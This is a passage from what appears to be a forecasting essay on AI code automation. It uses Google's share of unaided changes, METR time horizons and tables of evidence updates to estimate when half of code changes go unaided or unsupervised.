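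Extending a trend in a straight line can quickly produce impossible values. The share of Google's code that AI writes rose from 50% to 75% in about six months, and at that rate it would reach 100% in October 2026 and 125% the following April. Time horizons have a less obvious limit, which is the length of the tasks used to measure them. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, explains that the hardest tasks in METR's suite at the time took people about 30 hours, yet the confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 extended to 66 hours. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have changed an estimate of about 14.5 hours to eight or 20. At 4.3 months per doubling, progress from eight to 20 hours would take nearly six months.

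It is easiest to count a trend twice when many publications report the same finding. METR's assessment of Anthropic is the source for Lorica's article, for Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), and for much of the AI Futures Project's November forecast, so together they are one piece of evidence about the acceleration.

A forecaster can make the same error in the arithmetic. OpenAI's gain of 0.15 a month already includes whatever help AI gave in building better agents between March and October. Multiplying it by METR's 1.9-fold acceleration would give 0.285 a month and a wait of seven months instead of 13. An adjustment is justified only for acceleration beyond what the measured period already includes.

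### What should move the date

The most useful new evidence would be another figure from Google, measured the same way. By April 2027, 25% of changes would be unaided at the fast speed, 18% at the middle speed and 16% at the slow speed. To update the forecast, a forecaster multiplies each speed's weight by how likely the new figure would be at that speed, then rescales the weights to add up to 100%.

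The likelihoods depend on how noisy the figure is. Assume a typical error of 0.3 in log-odds, which would make a true 12% look like 9% or 16%, and assume that a stall leaves the share at 12%. A reported 25% would then be about three times as likely at the fast speed as at the middle one, and seven times as likely as at the slow one. The new weights and median dates would be:

| Share reported for April 2027 | Fast | Middle | Slow | Stall | Median date for half unaided |
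|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 59% | 32% | 8% | Under 1% | February 2028 |
| 17% | 9% | 54% | 32% | 5% | April 2029 |
| 12% | 1% | 34% | 39% | 26% | September 2030 |

A reported 17% would hardly change the forecast, because it fits the middle and slow speeds almost equally well. A forecaster would need a later or more precise figure to tell the two apart. The middle speed implies 25% by October 2027, and the slow speed implies 20%.

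The table below gives updates for the next six to twelve months, relative to medians of February 2029 for half unaided and July 2030 for half unsupervised. The rows for Google's share come from the calculation above. The rows for a pause and for a wait between models start from the middle speed with an even split, and the other rows are judgments.

| Observation | Half unaided | Half unsupervised |
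|---|---|---|
| Google reports 25% unaided for April 2027 | 12 months earlier | 18 months earlier |
| Google reports 17% | 2 months later | 4 months later |
| Google still reports 12% | 19 months later | 27 months later |
| OpenAI's unaided success on two-to-four-hour tasks reaches 68% by April 2027, as its log-odds trend predicts | 2 to 3 months earlier | 2 to 4 months earlier |
| The same OpenAI figure is below 55% | 4 to 6 months later | 6 to 9 months later |
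| Google begins merging a large class of production changes unread | No change | About 6 months earlier |
| Unread agent code causes a serious outage or security breach at a leading company | Up to 2 months later | 6 to 12 months later |
| A new law requires a person to read more than half of Google's changes | No change | No date until the law changes |
| The leading companies begin a 12-month pause in building new models | About 6 months later | 6 to 12 months later |
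| A rule adds a three-month wait before each new generation of models | 5 months later | 8 to 9 months later |
| A new model sets a benchmark record that fits the existing trend | No change | No change |
| A company changes how it counts interventions | No change, but a wider range | No change, but a wider range |

These shifts can overlap, so a forecaster shouldn't simply add them together. If Google reports 25% in the same month that OpenAI reports 68%, both figures may reflect the same new generation of models, and most of the update should come from Google's own number. A serious outage may also lead to the law that requires more review, and a forecaster who has already allowed for that reaction should move the date less when the law passes.

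A forecaster should update more on an incident if it changes what companies allow. After an outage, the forecaster should check whether the company has resumed reviewing a whole class of changes or only repaired the fault. If it has resumed review only for high-risk changes, the predicted date for half of changes to go unsupervised needn't move, because low-risk changes can still make up that half.

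Deliberate slowdowns also make the figures harder to interpret. Anthropic expects its published measures to shift if companies coordinate on pace. A fall in Claude's share of research work during a pause wouldn't show that Claude had become less capable, because people might have chosen to do more of the work themselves. Anthropic also plans to give evaluators from several outside organisations access to its systems, partly to monitor such measures. A figure they confirm should count for more than the same figure from the company alone.

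There may be no new figure. CSET points out that outsiders depend almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases of information from companies". If Google publishes nothing comparable by late 2027, that would be weak evidence in either direction. A forecaster should then widen the range around each speed's central date without moving the date itself. If the original forecast had used a factor of 1.8 instead of 1.5, the chance of reaching half unaided by the end of 2027 would have been 20% instead of 16%, because a wider range makes both early and late dates more likely.
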